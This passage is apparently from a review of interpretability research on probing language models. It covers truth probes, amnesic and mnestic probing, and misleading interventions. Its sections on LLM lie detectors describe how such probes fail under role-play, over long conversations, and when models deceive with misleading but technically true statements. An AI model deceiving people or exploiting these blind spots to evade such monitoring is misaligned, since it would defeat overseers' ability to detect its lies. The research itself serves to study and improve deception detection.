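For the last column, the training set included the original version of every test statement, as well as negated statements about the other subject. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, even though their training data covered both the facts and the use of "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than a representation of truth itself. That feature can't have been pairing alone, because a probe that ignored "not" completely would classify each negated fact the same way as the original and be right about only 18% of them. The probes' actual accuracy of 37–41% suggests that they had learned a mixture of pairing and something else.

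They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 and that needs no labels. It uses pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains the probe's output p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when one of the outputs is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The probes had a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for statements with it. They had learned to detect negation, which keeps both terms small whether or not the statements are true. Burns and colleagues' method includes a normalisation step to prevent this, but it didn't work on these statements.

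More varied training data would exclude some correlates, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it can't exclude them all, because researchers can only train on statements they can label with confidence. This rules out statements like "France is hexagonal". Among the rest, "true" hardly differs from "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". Requiring consistency doesn't help either, since the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed also add up to 1.

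A training set won't distinguish truth from every other property a probe could conceivably track, but researchers can test the alternatives they have thought of. For example, they can use popular misconceptions that are plainly false to separate truth from common belief.

### Directions that generalise better

Marks and Tegmark used simple, unambiguous statements and compared the directions that separate true from false in different datasets. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but the same in LLaMA-2-70B. Within the 13B model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations also changed across layers, from opposite in early layers to perpendicular and then to the same in later layers.

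They suggest that this depends on how prominent truth is compared with features like close association. The imagined vectors show how this could work. If the truth entry has size t and the pairing entry has size a, a probe trained on plain statements finds the direction (t, a), while one trained on negated statements finds (t, −a). The cosine of the angle between them is

(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The cosine is −0.8 when t is 1 and a is 3, 0 when t and a are equal, and 0.8 when t is 3 and a is 1. The network could therefore encode truth along one fixed direction, and probes trained on different statements would still pick out different directions.

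Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on one dataset generalised to others, and concluded that large enough models linearly represent the truth of factual statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason a model would learn this. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on such data, and it first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

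### Lies told in character

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, with an ordinary answer and an in-character answer to each question. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its default assistant self.

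Their scores give the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer above every true one. In the first test, each answer appeared after the instructions that had produced it. A probe could do well on this test just by detecting whether the instructions described a character. To prevent that, von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers after the character's instructions. A separate test compared true answers that broke the instructions with false answers that obeyed them. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

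The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first probe follows Marks and Tegmark, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who published a lie detector in 2024. Bürger also co-authored the new study.

| Training data | Own instructions | Character's instructions for both | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
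| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to identical instructions | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Plain and negated chat replies, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Training on negated statements therefore wasn't enough. The probe that scored 0.032 separated correct from incorrect sums almost perfectly, but the wrong way round, so it seems to have tracked something more like instruction-following.

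Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row. Its training data include questions that the model has been told to answer incorrectly, along with both possible answers, so truth and obedience conflict. They admit that its perfect score on the sums is unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data included no characters. But removing known correlates may not be enough. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and on two similar tests for other correlates. Yet it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions, so something that nobody had identified must have lowered its score.

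Even a perfect probe for truth would miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

### A direction that reverses during a conversation

A probe's classifications can also reverse within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. An early probe's classifications reversed as soon as the user announced "opposite day", so the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data.

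They then had the model read a conversation in which it supposedly talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The probe still classified answers to basic science questions correctly, but on questions about claims made in the conversation, it scored the non-factual answers as more factual than the factual ones. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. When Gemma read a debate in which it played both sides on whether it was conscious, the probe's classifications switched back and forth with the role. Stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect.

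The direction may have encoded factuality at the start of the conversation and something else by the end. Or it may always have encoded what the current character takes to be true, which matched the facts until the character changed. Lampinen and colleagues favour explaining the shift as role-play rather than as a change in the model's beliefs. If that is right, the probe picked out the same thing throughout, but it was wrongly labelled "factual".

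Gemma 3 27B may also keep track of what its default self would say. In the study of characters, von Klinski and colleagues' new probe always scored at least 0.9 on this model in both arrangements. But they tested only single questions, not conversations that gradually draw the model into a role.

### What does a failed probe show?

Levinstein and Herrmann's results may mean that their probes found no representation of truth, or that they found a representation of a property close to truth, such as "true and contains no negation". Neither possibility implies that LLaMA has no representation of truth. In the example with Paris, the network encoded truth separately, but the probe missed it because it blended truth with pairing. Levinstein and Herrmann consider whether language models have beliefs an open empirical question.

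Yetman replies that any network, whether the probe or the model under study, can learn a correlate in place of the intended property. He compares the problem to BERT's reliance on overlapping words. In his view, a successful probe still shows that the activations carry correlational information about truth, even if they do so through something else. Similarly, neurons in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their activity as information about objects.

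Yetman is right about information, but carrying information is a weaker requirement than re-identification. In the table of statements about Paris, knowing whether a plain statement pairs the city with its own country gives 1 bit about whether the statement is true. The same holds for the negated statements, because someone who knew the probe was always wrong about them could reverse its answers. But if all four statements are equally likely and we don't know which are negated, pairing gives 0 bits about truth. Whether a state carries information about truth can therefore depend on which statements the researcher includes.

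Levinstein and Herrmann compare the reversed case to having an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. You can make excellent forecasts by reversing his advice. The forecasts draw on information from him, but they aren't what he believes. To defend the comparison with the visual cortex, Yetman would need evidence that the model's later layers treat the correlate as a sign of truth.

### Probing for whole propositions

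A truth probe classifies a statement as true or false, but someone has to supply the statement. The probe doesn't reveal which unstated claims a model is relying on. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to know what those claims are, and that finding individual concepts isn't enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans".

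Probes can sometimes decode a whole proposition. Chalmers cites a 2021 experiment in which Belinda Li and colleagues used probes on a network's activations to decode whether a key was in a chest in a small imaginary world. He also cites the Othello probes, where one proposition might be that there is a black disc on e4.

But each proposition needs its own probe, so a researcher can't use this method to discover a proposition she hasn't thought of. She also has to know whether the proposition is true in each training example, which is easy for a board game but much harder for most of what people discuss. Probes of this kind detect something like belief, so it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities.

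Feng and colleagues partly overcame the first problem in 2024. One of their probes finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. Together they can output a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy", without a separate probe for each of the 5,000 such propositions that 100 names and 50 countries allow. But the method must identify "Greg" whichever country he is paired with, so it relies on re-identification even more than an ordinary probe does. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but still far from open-ended.

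### Same direction, same accuracy or same effect?

Cao's demand for re-identification is easy to meet if it only means using the same direction again, because a researcher can apply a probe's weights to any new activation vector and get an output. The researcher could instead train a second probe in the new setting and compare the two directions, but the Paris example shows that they can differ even when the encoding of truth stays the same. The chakra conversation shows that a fixed direction can produce opposite classifications.

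Accuracy is a better test, though it depends on the researcher's labels as well as on the state. A probe for pairing scores 0% on negated statements if the labels are "true" and "false", even though it picks out the same state as before. By Cao's standard, the claim that the state represents truth fails here, but the state could still be a good candidate for representing pairing. Equal accuracy in a new setting therefore supports the original label only if its likely rivals would have produced a different score there.

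The most demanding test is whether changing the state has the same effect in both settings. Suppose a model is given "Paris is in Japan" and asked whether it is true. A researcher shifts the state towards the region the probe classifies as "true", and the model's answer changes from "false" to "true". This result fits truth, but it also fits pairing, since the model might now be treating Japan as the country Paris belongs to. Repeating the edit on "Paris is not in Japan" would help distinguish the two. The model should still answer "true" if the state represents truth, but switch to "false" if it represents pairing. The "same effect" has to mean an effect that fits the same role, because the right output depends on the sentence.

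Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations along a fixed direction could change a model's behaviour in opposite ways at different points in a conversation. But they edited the activations before the model answered, whereas their probes read the activations at the answer, so the result doesn't directly test the states the probes found.

If re-identifying a state means finding one that has the same effect, re-identification is no longer separate from Cao's second condition, manipulation, because the researcher has to manipulate the state in more than one setting to know that she has found it again. How many settings she needs depends on what she wants the probe for, as one would expect on Cao's view. For a study of how LLaMA stores facts about cities, plain and negated statements might be enough. A lie detector also has to work when the model is playing a character, and in that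 setting the "Did you lie?" probe ranked most of the lies above the true answers.

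## Is the decoded information used by the network?

A probe can give the right answer in every setting while reading information that the network never uses. Cao asks for manipulation partly to rule out such cases, and realists count being used as part of what makes something a representation. Several experiments show that networks carry information they don't need, but it is much harder to show that a network doesn't use a particular piece of information.

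### Properties the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which one grammatical property was useless. Given two sentences, the network had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. From a standard set of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the network choose an answer. They trained another network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Then they froze both networks and trained probes to predict tense from the networks' sentence vectors, using separate sentences in the past and present tense. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object.

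The table shows the probes' accuracy on one of the four types of network they tested. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained on pairs where the property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probes couldn't have got these scores by memorising words, because the verbs and nouns that determined the test sentences' labels didn't occur in the probes' training data.

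Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which an earlier model had learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network trained on all the pairs. So tense may have been useful for the task that produced the word vectors. But the learned word vectors don't fully explain the result, because with random ones, probes still did about equally well whether tense had varied in training (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

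The control wasn't perfect. The automatic labels for tense agreed with the established ones only 89% of the time, so the data probably still included some present-tense sentences. A second experiment avoids this problem. The network had to determine whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* started with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect whether a string contained a *c* with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but retained less information about the *c*, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

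### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding tries to turn the difference between carrying information and using it into something researchers can test. The vehicle in this account is a pattern of activations, meaning the set of activation vectors that a network produces for all the inputs of some task. Such a pattern represents a property if three criteria hold:

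- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an individual activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of its input.

Harding takes these criteria from existing theories, including Shea's, and treats them as building blocks, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. The researcher stipulates the task, so the network's history doesn't affect the verdict. A trained network and its accidental duplicate would be judged the same way, as they are on Cao's view. Harding suggests that the approach could count as a form of Cao's pragmatism.

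A pattern meets the information criterion if some probe can predict the property on held-out inputs with a loss below a chosen threshold. This says nothing about individual vectors. A single vector has no mutual information with anything, because something that never varies can't reduce uncertainty. Harding therefore defines the information in one vector relative to a probe g, as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction:

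−H(g(h(s)))

With two labels, this ranges from −1 bit, when the probe gives each label a probability of 0.5, to 0 bits, when it gives one label a probability of 1. It measures the probe's confidence, regardless of whether the prediction is correct. In the toy example, the probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.73 for "Those sheep are grazing", whose subject is plural. The vector carries −0.84 bits relative to that probe, and the figure would be the same if the subject were singular.

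Use requires an intervention. The researcher reduces the information in the vector, leaves the vector otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. But the information has to fall relative to how the later layers decode it, and nobody knows how they do that. We know every multiplication they perform, but this doesn't tell us how they handle something like grammatical number. Harding's solution is to use probes as stand-ins for the ways in which the later layers might decode the property. Two provisional constraints limit which probes are plausible:

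- **Linearity:** the probe is linear. Harding cites evidence that even highly nonlinear networks may decode information linearly.
- **Size:** no smaller probe of the same kind does at least as well.

This gives control tasks a different purpose. Hewitt and Liang used them to find probes that don't memorise words. For Harding, such probes are better stand-ins for the later layers, which presumably don't decode by memorising either. That assumption seems safe for regular plurals like "dogs", but less safe for "mice" and "geese", which a network may have to learn one by one.

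An edit a, which turns one activation vector into another, satisfies the *ablate condition* if

H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s))) for every successful stand-in g

The edit must make every successful stand-in less certain about the property. It must also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly unchanged, which is the *control condition*. If an edit that meets both conditions makes the output worse "in an expected way", the network uses the information on that input.

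### Removing number from one vector

In the toy network, the subject of "The dogs near the tree bark" has the vector (4, 1). Suppose a researcher removes the part of this vector that lies along the probe's direction, (1, −1). That part is 1.5 × (1, −1), so subtracting it leaves (2.5, 2.5).

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (4, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| h₁ − h₂ | 3 | 0 |
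| Probe's probabilities for plural and singular | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| h₁ + h₂ | 5 | 5 |

The first entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, which is 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits. The edit has raised the probe's entropy to its maximum, so the ablate condition holds for this probe. The sum of the entries hasn't changed, so if the network uses the sum to choose between "bark" and "growl", that choice should stay the same.

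Suppose that before the edit the network gave "bark" a probability of 99% and "barks" 1%. If it gives them 50% each afterwards, this is good evidence that it was using the subject's number. If nothing changes, the edit provides no such evidence. The network might instead start to prefer "barked" to both. That output is worse, but losing the subject's number wouldn't explain a change of tense, so Harding would take it as a sign that the edit had disturbed some other property and violated the control condition.

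The ablate condition has to hold for every stand-in because the probe might not match what the later layers do. The second probe from earlier, with weights (3, −4), labelled all seven sentences the same way as the first. Moving the activation from (4, 1) to (2.5, 2.5) changes this probe's score from 8 to −2.5 and raises its entropy from 0.004 to 0.39 bits, so the edit still passes. But the probe now gives "singular" a probability of 0.92. If the later layers decoded number in the same way, the network would switch to "barks" instead of giving the two forms similar probabilities. Even when an edit satisfies the ablate condition, the effect to expect depends on which stand-in is right.

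Nobody can train every plausible probe or control for every other property. Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample, and controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations. Harding again agrees with Cao that how closely an experiment must approximate the ideal depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

### Correcting a mistake

Harding illustrates the misrepresentation criterion with an imagined case. BERT has been trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". Someone suggests that BERT has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb.

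To test this, the researcher needs a *modify intervention*, which moves the prediction of every successful stand-in closer to some chosen distribution q:

D(q ‖ g(a(h(s)))) < D(q ‖ g(h(s)))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a probe's prediction is from q. The control condition applies as before. Harding calls the edit a *correct intervention* if q is the truth, in this case "noun" with probability 1. If this edit improves the output as expected, by making BERT more likely to accept the sentence, then the vector misrepresented the property.

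The toy network's vector for "sheep" is (3, 4), and the network predicts "is" rather than "are". Adding (1, −1) gives (4, 3), which raises the probe's probability for "plural" from 0.27 to 0.73. The divergence from the truth falls from 1.89 to 0.45 bits, and the network switches to "are". By this test, the original vector misrepresented the subject's number.

But the edit also changes the output that a probe for a final -s would give, because a single direction encodes both properties. The control condition excludes such edits, yet no edit to h₁ − h₂ could change one property without the other. Harding accepts that when no edit can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents. So Harding's criteria are better for testing whether a network uses a state than for determining what the state represents.

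### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT needs various grammatical properties to predict words. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activation vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier uses, as in the step from (4, 1) to (2.5, 2.5).
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until the classifier does at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label.
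4. Feed the edited vectors to the rest of the network and measure how well it still predicts words.
5. Compare the result with removing the same number of random directions.

The repetition matters because a network may encode a property along several directions, and removing one leaves the others readable.

BERT predicted 94% of words correctly when nothing was removed from its last layer, because the input in this experiment included the words it had to predict.

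| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
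| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can find the start and end of phrases fairly well, but removing this information did not make the network's output worse. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the property. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that a good probe score doesn't guarantee that removing the property will affect the output.

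They conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their evidence is weak. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions leaves very little of the vector, so removing random directions did nearly as much damage as removing grammatical relations. In a second version of the experiment, where BERT had to predict masked words from their context, accuracy fell to 4.7% whether the researchers removed grammatical relations or random directions.

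The evidence on parts of speech is better because the errors were the kind one would expect from a network that has lost the information about which part of speech belongs in the gap. This evidence therefore also meets Harding's requirement. When the researchers removed the 12 tags in the masked version, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or a verb rose from 200 to 3,982.

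The null result for phrase boundaries applies only to the last layer when BERT could see the word. When the word was masked, removing phrase boundaries from that layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers had a larger effect, so BERT may use them to compute later states but no longer use them in the last layer.

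Later layers can also restore what the researcher removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The edit had removed only what a linear classifier could find, and later layers made most of the information linearly readable again.

Harding objects that the method is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because later layers may decode a property nonlinearly, and nonlinear probes can still find properties that this method has supposedly removed. It is too strong because it drives linear probes to complete uncertainty, when the ablate condition only asks for less certainty, and it may damage other properties whose directions overlap with the ones removed. Harding proposes searching for a smaller edit by changing the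 vector step by step to reduce

L = L_Z + Σ λ_Y L_Y

where L_Z is the cross-entropy between the prediction for property Z and the prediction the researcher wants, L_Y is the cross-entropy between the original and the new prediction for another property Y, and λ_Y sets how much weight to give to preserving Y. Li, Hopkins and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT used only the first term. Harding offers this as a suggestion for future experiments.

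### Removing the answer itself

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) applied amnesic probing to a task where the researchers knew which properties determine the right answer. The networks had to judge whether a sentence implies a second sentence that replaces one phrase with another. "She owns a poodle" implies "She owns a dog", but "She owns no dog" implies "She owns no poodle". The right answer depends only on how the two phrases are related (more general, more specific or neither) and on whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of the inference.

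The table shows, in percentage points, how removing each property changed the accuracy of two versions of RoBERTa. Both versions were about 80% accurate before the edits, and probes could find both properties in each.

| Property removed | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Direction of the context | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Both together | +0.32 | −1.67 |
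| The correct answer | −1.57 | −16.53 |

By the reasoning behind amnesic probing, neither version makes much use of the two properties that determine the answer. A network might have found a shortcut that avoids them, though Rozanova and colleagues think this unlikely. The result in the last row is harder to explain. When the researchers treated the correct answer as another property and removed it from the vectors just before the final classifier, the first version performed almost as well as before.

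The removal must have left information about the answer in the vectors, because the network still chose the right answer 78% of the time afterward. Linear probes could no longer decode that information, but the network's own classifier could. If that classifier is linear, as Rozanova and colleagues say, the search for linear probes missed one with 78% accuracy. If it isn't, the information survived in a nonlinear form. Either way, the edit didn't satisfy Harding's ablate condition, because the stand-ins didn't include the network's actual decoder.

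Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vectors contain many redundant signals and that the method removed too few directions to affect them. The random control can't reveal this, because removing a few random directions from such large vectors never has any effect either.

They therefore propose the reverse edit, *mnestic* probing, which keeps only the directions the probes have found. If P is the matrix that removes a property, amnesic probing replaces h with Ph, and mnestic probing replaces it with h − Ph. The toy vector (4, 1) becomes (4, 1) − (2.5, 2.5) = (1.5, −1.5). The difference between the entries is still 3, so the network still writes a plural verb. Mnestic probing tests whether the directions it keeps are enough for the network, rather than whether the network needs them, as amnesic probing does. When a network has spare copies of some information, the directions that carry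 one copy can be enough without being necessary.

This worked better. Accuracy rose steeply as the researchers restored the directions for the answer, for both properties together, and for the relation between the phrases. For the direction of the context, it rose only a little faster than with random directions, so whether the network uses that property remains in doubt. Mnestic results need many comparisons with random directions, because restoring more directions tends to raise accuracy regardless of what they encode. In some runs, restoring as few as three random directions matched the accuracy of the full vector.

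### One position or many?

A network can also store spare copies at several tokens. Suppose it stores a subject's number at two positions, as 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and writes a plural verb if the two values add up to more than zero. If a researcher sets only one of the values to zero, the sum is still positive for a plural subject, so the verb doesn't change. If she tests each position separately, she will conclude that the network uses neither, even though the verb depends entirely on these two values.

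Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, found something similar for in-context learning, where a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They used eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals or writing it twice, and gave Llama 3.2 3B five examples of one task followed by a new input. Their probe assigned each activation vector to the task with the nearest average vector. At the last token of the last example, it identified the task with 100% accuracy from the fourth layer onwards.

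They then replaced the vector at that token with the average vector from prompts for a different task. If the vector had controlled the task, the model should have switched to the other task, but it did not at any of the 28 layers. Setting the vector to zero at a middle layer did not change the model's accuracy either.

Replacing the vectors at many positions did work for at least some tasks. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the vectors for all the example tokens at layer 8, the model switched from repeating words to capitalising them in 96% of trials. Replacing only the vectors for the examples' outputs gave 94%, and replacing only those for their inputs gave 0%. For three pairs of tasks that transferred well, replacing the vectors for all the output tokens, about 19 of them, produced a switch 90% of the time, compared with 10% for ten output tokens chosen at random.

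The 96% is for one favourable pair of tasks. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 pairs, and the individual results they list average only about 12%. Seven pairs reached 50% or more. Even in those cases, the vectors may encode the form of the output rather than the task itself. Cheng and Zhang conclude that they do, partly because nothing transferred between capitalising a word and capitalising it with a full stop added.

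The 100% accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a probe could often guess the task from the last token of an example alone. That token is part of the example's output, so it might be a number for one task, a word in capitals for another and "positive" for a third. The probe already had an accuracy of 75% at the first layer. The study shows that a probe can score perfectly at a position where replacing the vector changes nothing, even though information of the same general kind matters when the researcher changes enough positions together. It doesn't show that the model had a full representation of the task at that position and didn't use it.

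### Weak signals

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, give reasons to doubt that we can find what a network uses by looking for its strongest signals. They describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network generalised perfectly on both, and in both cases its last step was a linear classification based on the final hidden layer. But the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, and the nonlinear one for only about 5%.

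The gap arises partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. Another reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, and one that mixes them spreads the signal over more dimensions.

A linear probe for the hard feature should still do well on this network, because the network's own last layer is such a probe. The bias affects methods that start from the largest differences between activations. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, sorted the network's activations by the easy feature and showed no clear sign of the hard one. The autoencoders that describe activations in words may have the same problem, since a description can leave out a feature with 5% of the variance and still allow a good reconstruction.

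Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks by checking which inputs produced activations similar to one another within each network. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look particularly similar even to each other, though they all computed the same thing.

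Lampinen and colleagues adopt Cao's criteria and say that both features meet them. They also discuss a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Without the key, an ordinary probe has almost no chance of finding the information such a system uses. So a network could in principle use information that nobody can decode, as well as carry decodable information that it doesn't use.

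### What a failed intervention shows

When an edit has no effect, a researcher can usually conclude only that the network doesn't need the edited directions, at that layer and position, to produce that output. To show that the network doesn't use the property at all, she would have to remove every form of it that later layers could read, everywhere they could read it, and measure an output that would get worse without it.

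Rozanova and colleagues' removal of the correct answer suggests a check to run before trusting a null result. The researcher can apply the same edit to information the network certainly uses. If that has no effect either, the method is too weak for a null result to be good evidence that the network doesn't use the decoded information.

Elazar and colleagues' experiments on masked words include something close to this check. They removed only the distinction between determiners, such as "the", and all other words, which has two labels, as the start of a phrase does. Accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than one point. The method can therefore detect that BERT uses a two-label property, which makes the small effect of removing phrase boundaries more informative than the null results for RoBERTa. The comparison isn't exact, because they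 ran 60 rounds of removal for determiners and fewer than 30 for either phrase boundary.

Realists can easily accept that an intervention may miss a representation. Even for Cao, a failed edit counts only against the candidate that the researcher edited. In Cheng and Zhang's study, the state at the last token of the examples fails as a representation of what the model should do next. The states at all the output tokens together are a better candidate, at least for the task pairs where replacing them worked. On Cao's view, the single-position probe had picked out too small a vehicle, and the researchers learned this only by changing more of the network at once.

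## Can an intervention mislead as a probe can?

Some probe can identify almost any group of states, so Cao relies on manipulation to exclude gerrymandered candidates. In the toy network, manipulation excluded the group that put one boy together with several keys. But the researcher has to choose how to change the activations, and a poorly chosen change can produce the predicted output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. With enough freedom in that choice, the researcher can make even the boy-or-keys group pass the manipulation test.

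### The right output by an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that has three hidden units and outputs a copy of its input. Given x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second could, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it "dormant".

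Suppose the network is running on the input 1, and a researcher wants it to behave as if the input were 5. She could copy the third unit's value from a run on 5, which gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. She could instead replace the activation vector's component along the direction (1, 1, 0).

| | Run on 1 | Run on 5 | Run on 1 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | (1, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 5) | (3, 2, 1) |
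| Part along (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The output is again 5, although the edit changed only a unit that the output does not depend on and one that is normally inactive. Copying either unit alone would not change the output. The first unit's difference between the two runs determines how far the vector moves, and the second unit turns that movement into a change in the output.

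The direction (1, 1, 0) seems to meet Cao's conditions. A probe that adds the first two units always recovers the input, and the manipulation has the expected effect.

Many other directions would also pass. Let w₁ = (1, 0, 1) be the weights from the input, w₂ = (0, 2, 1) the weights to the output, and v a direction of length 1. Replacing the part along v with its value from a run on x′ gives

output = x + (x′ − x)(v · w₁)(v · w₂)

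where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first product measures how much the direction varies with the input, and the second how strongly it affects the output. The edit has the full effect whenever the two multiply to 1. For the third unit, this is 1 × 1. For (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, it is (1/√2) × (2/√2). Infinitely many directions satisfy this condition.

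### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model usually completes with the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that some attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to choose the other name.

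A multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, lies between these heads and seemed to contribute little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that replacing the activations along it has a desired effect. They wanted the model to choose the wrong name, as if the names had appeared in the other order. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output.

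In the table, a fall of 100% means that the model scores the right and wrong names equally on average, and a larger fall means that it scores the wrong one higher.

| What they replaced | Fall in preference for the right name | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
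| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the output ignores, as in the three-unit network. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part ignored by the three heads that mainly use this information. They also found an even stronger direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is poor evidence that the MLP learned to represent the order of the names.

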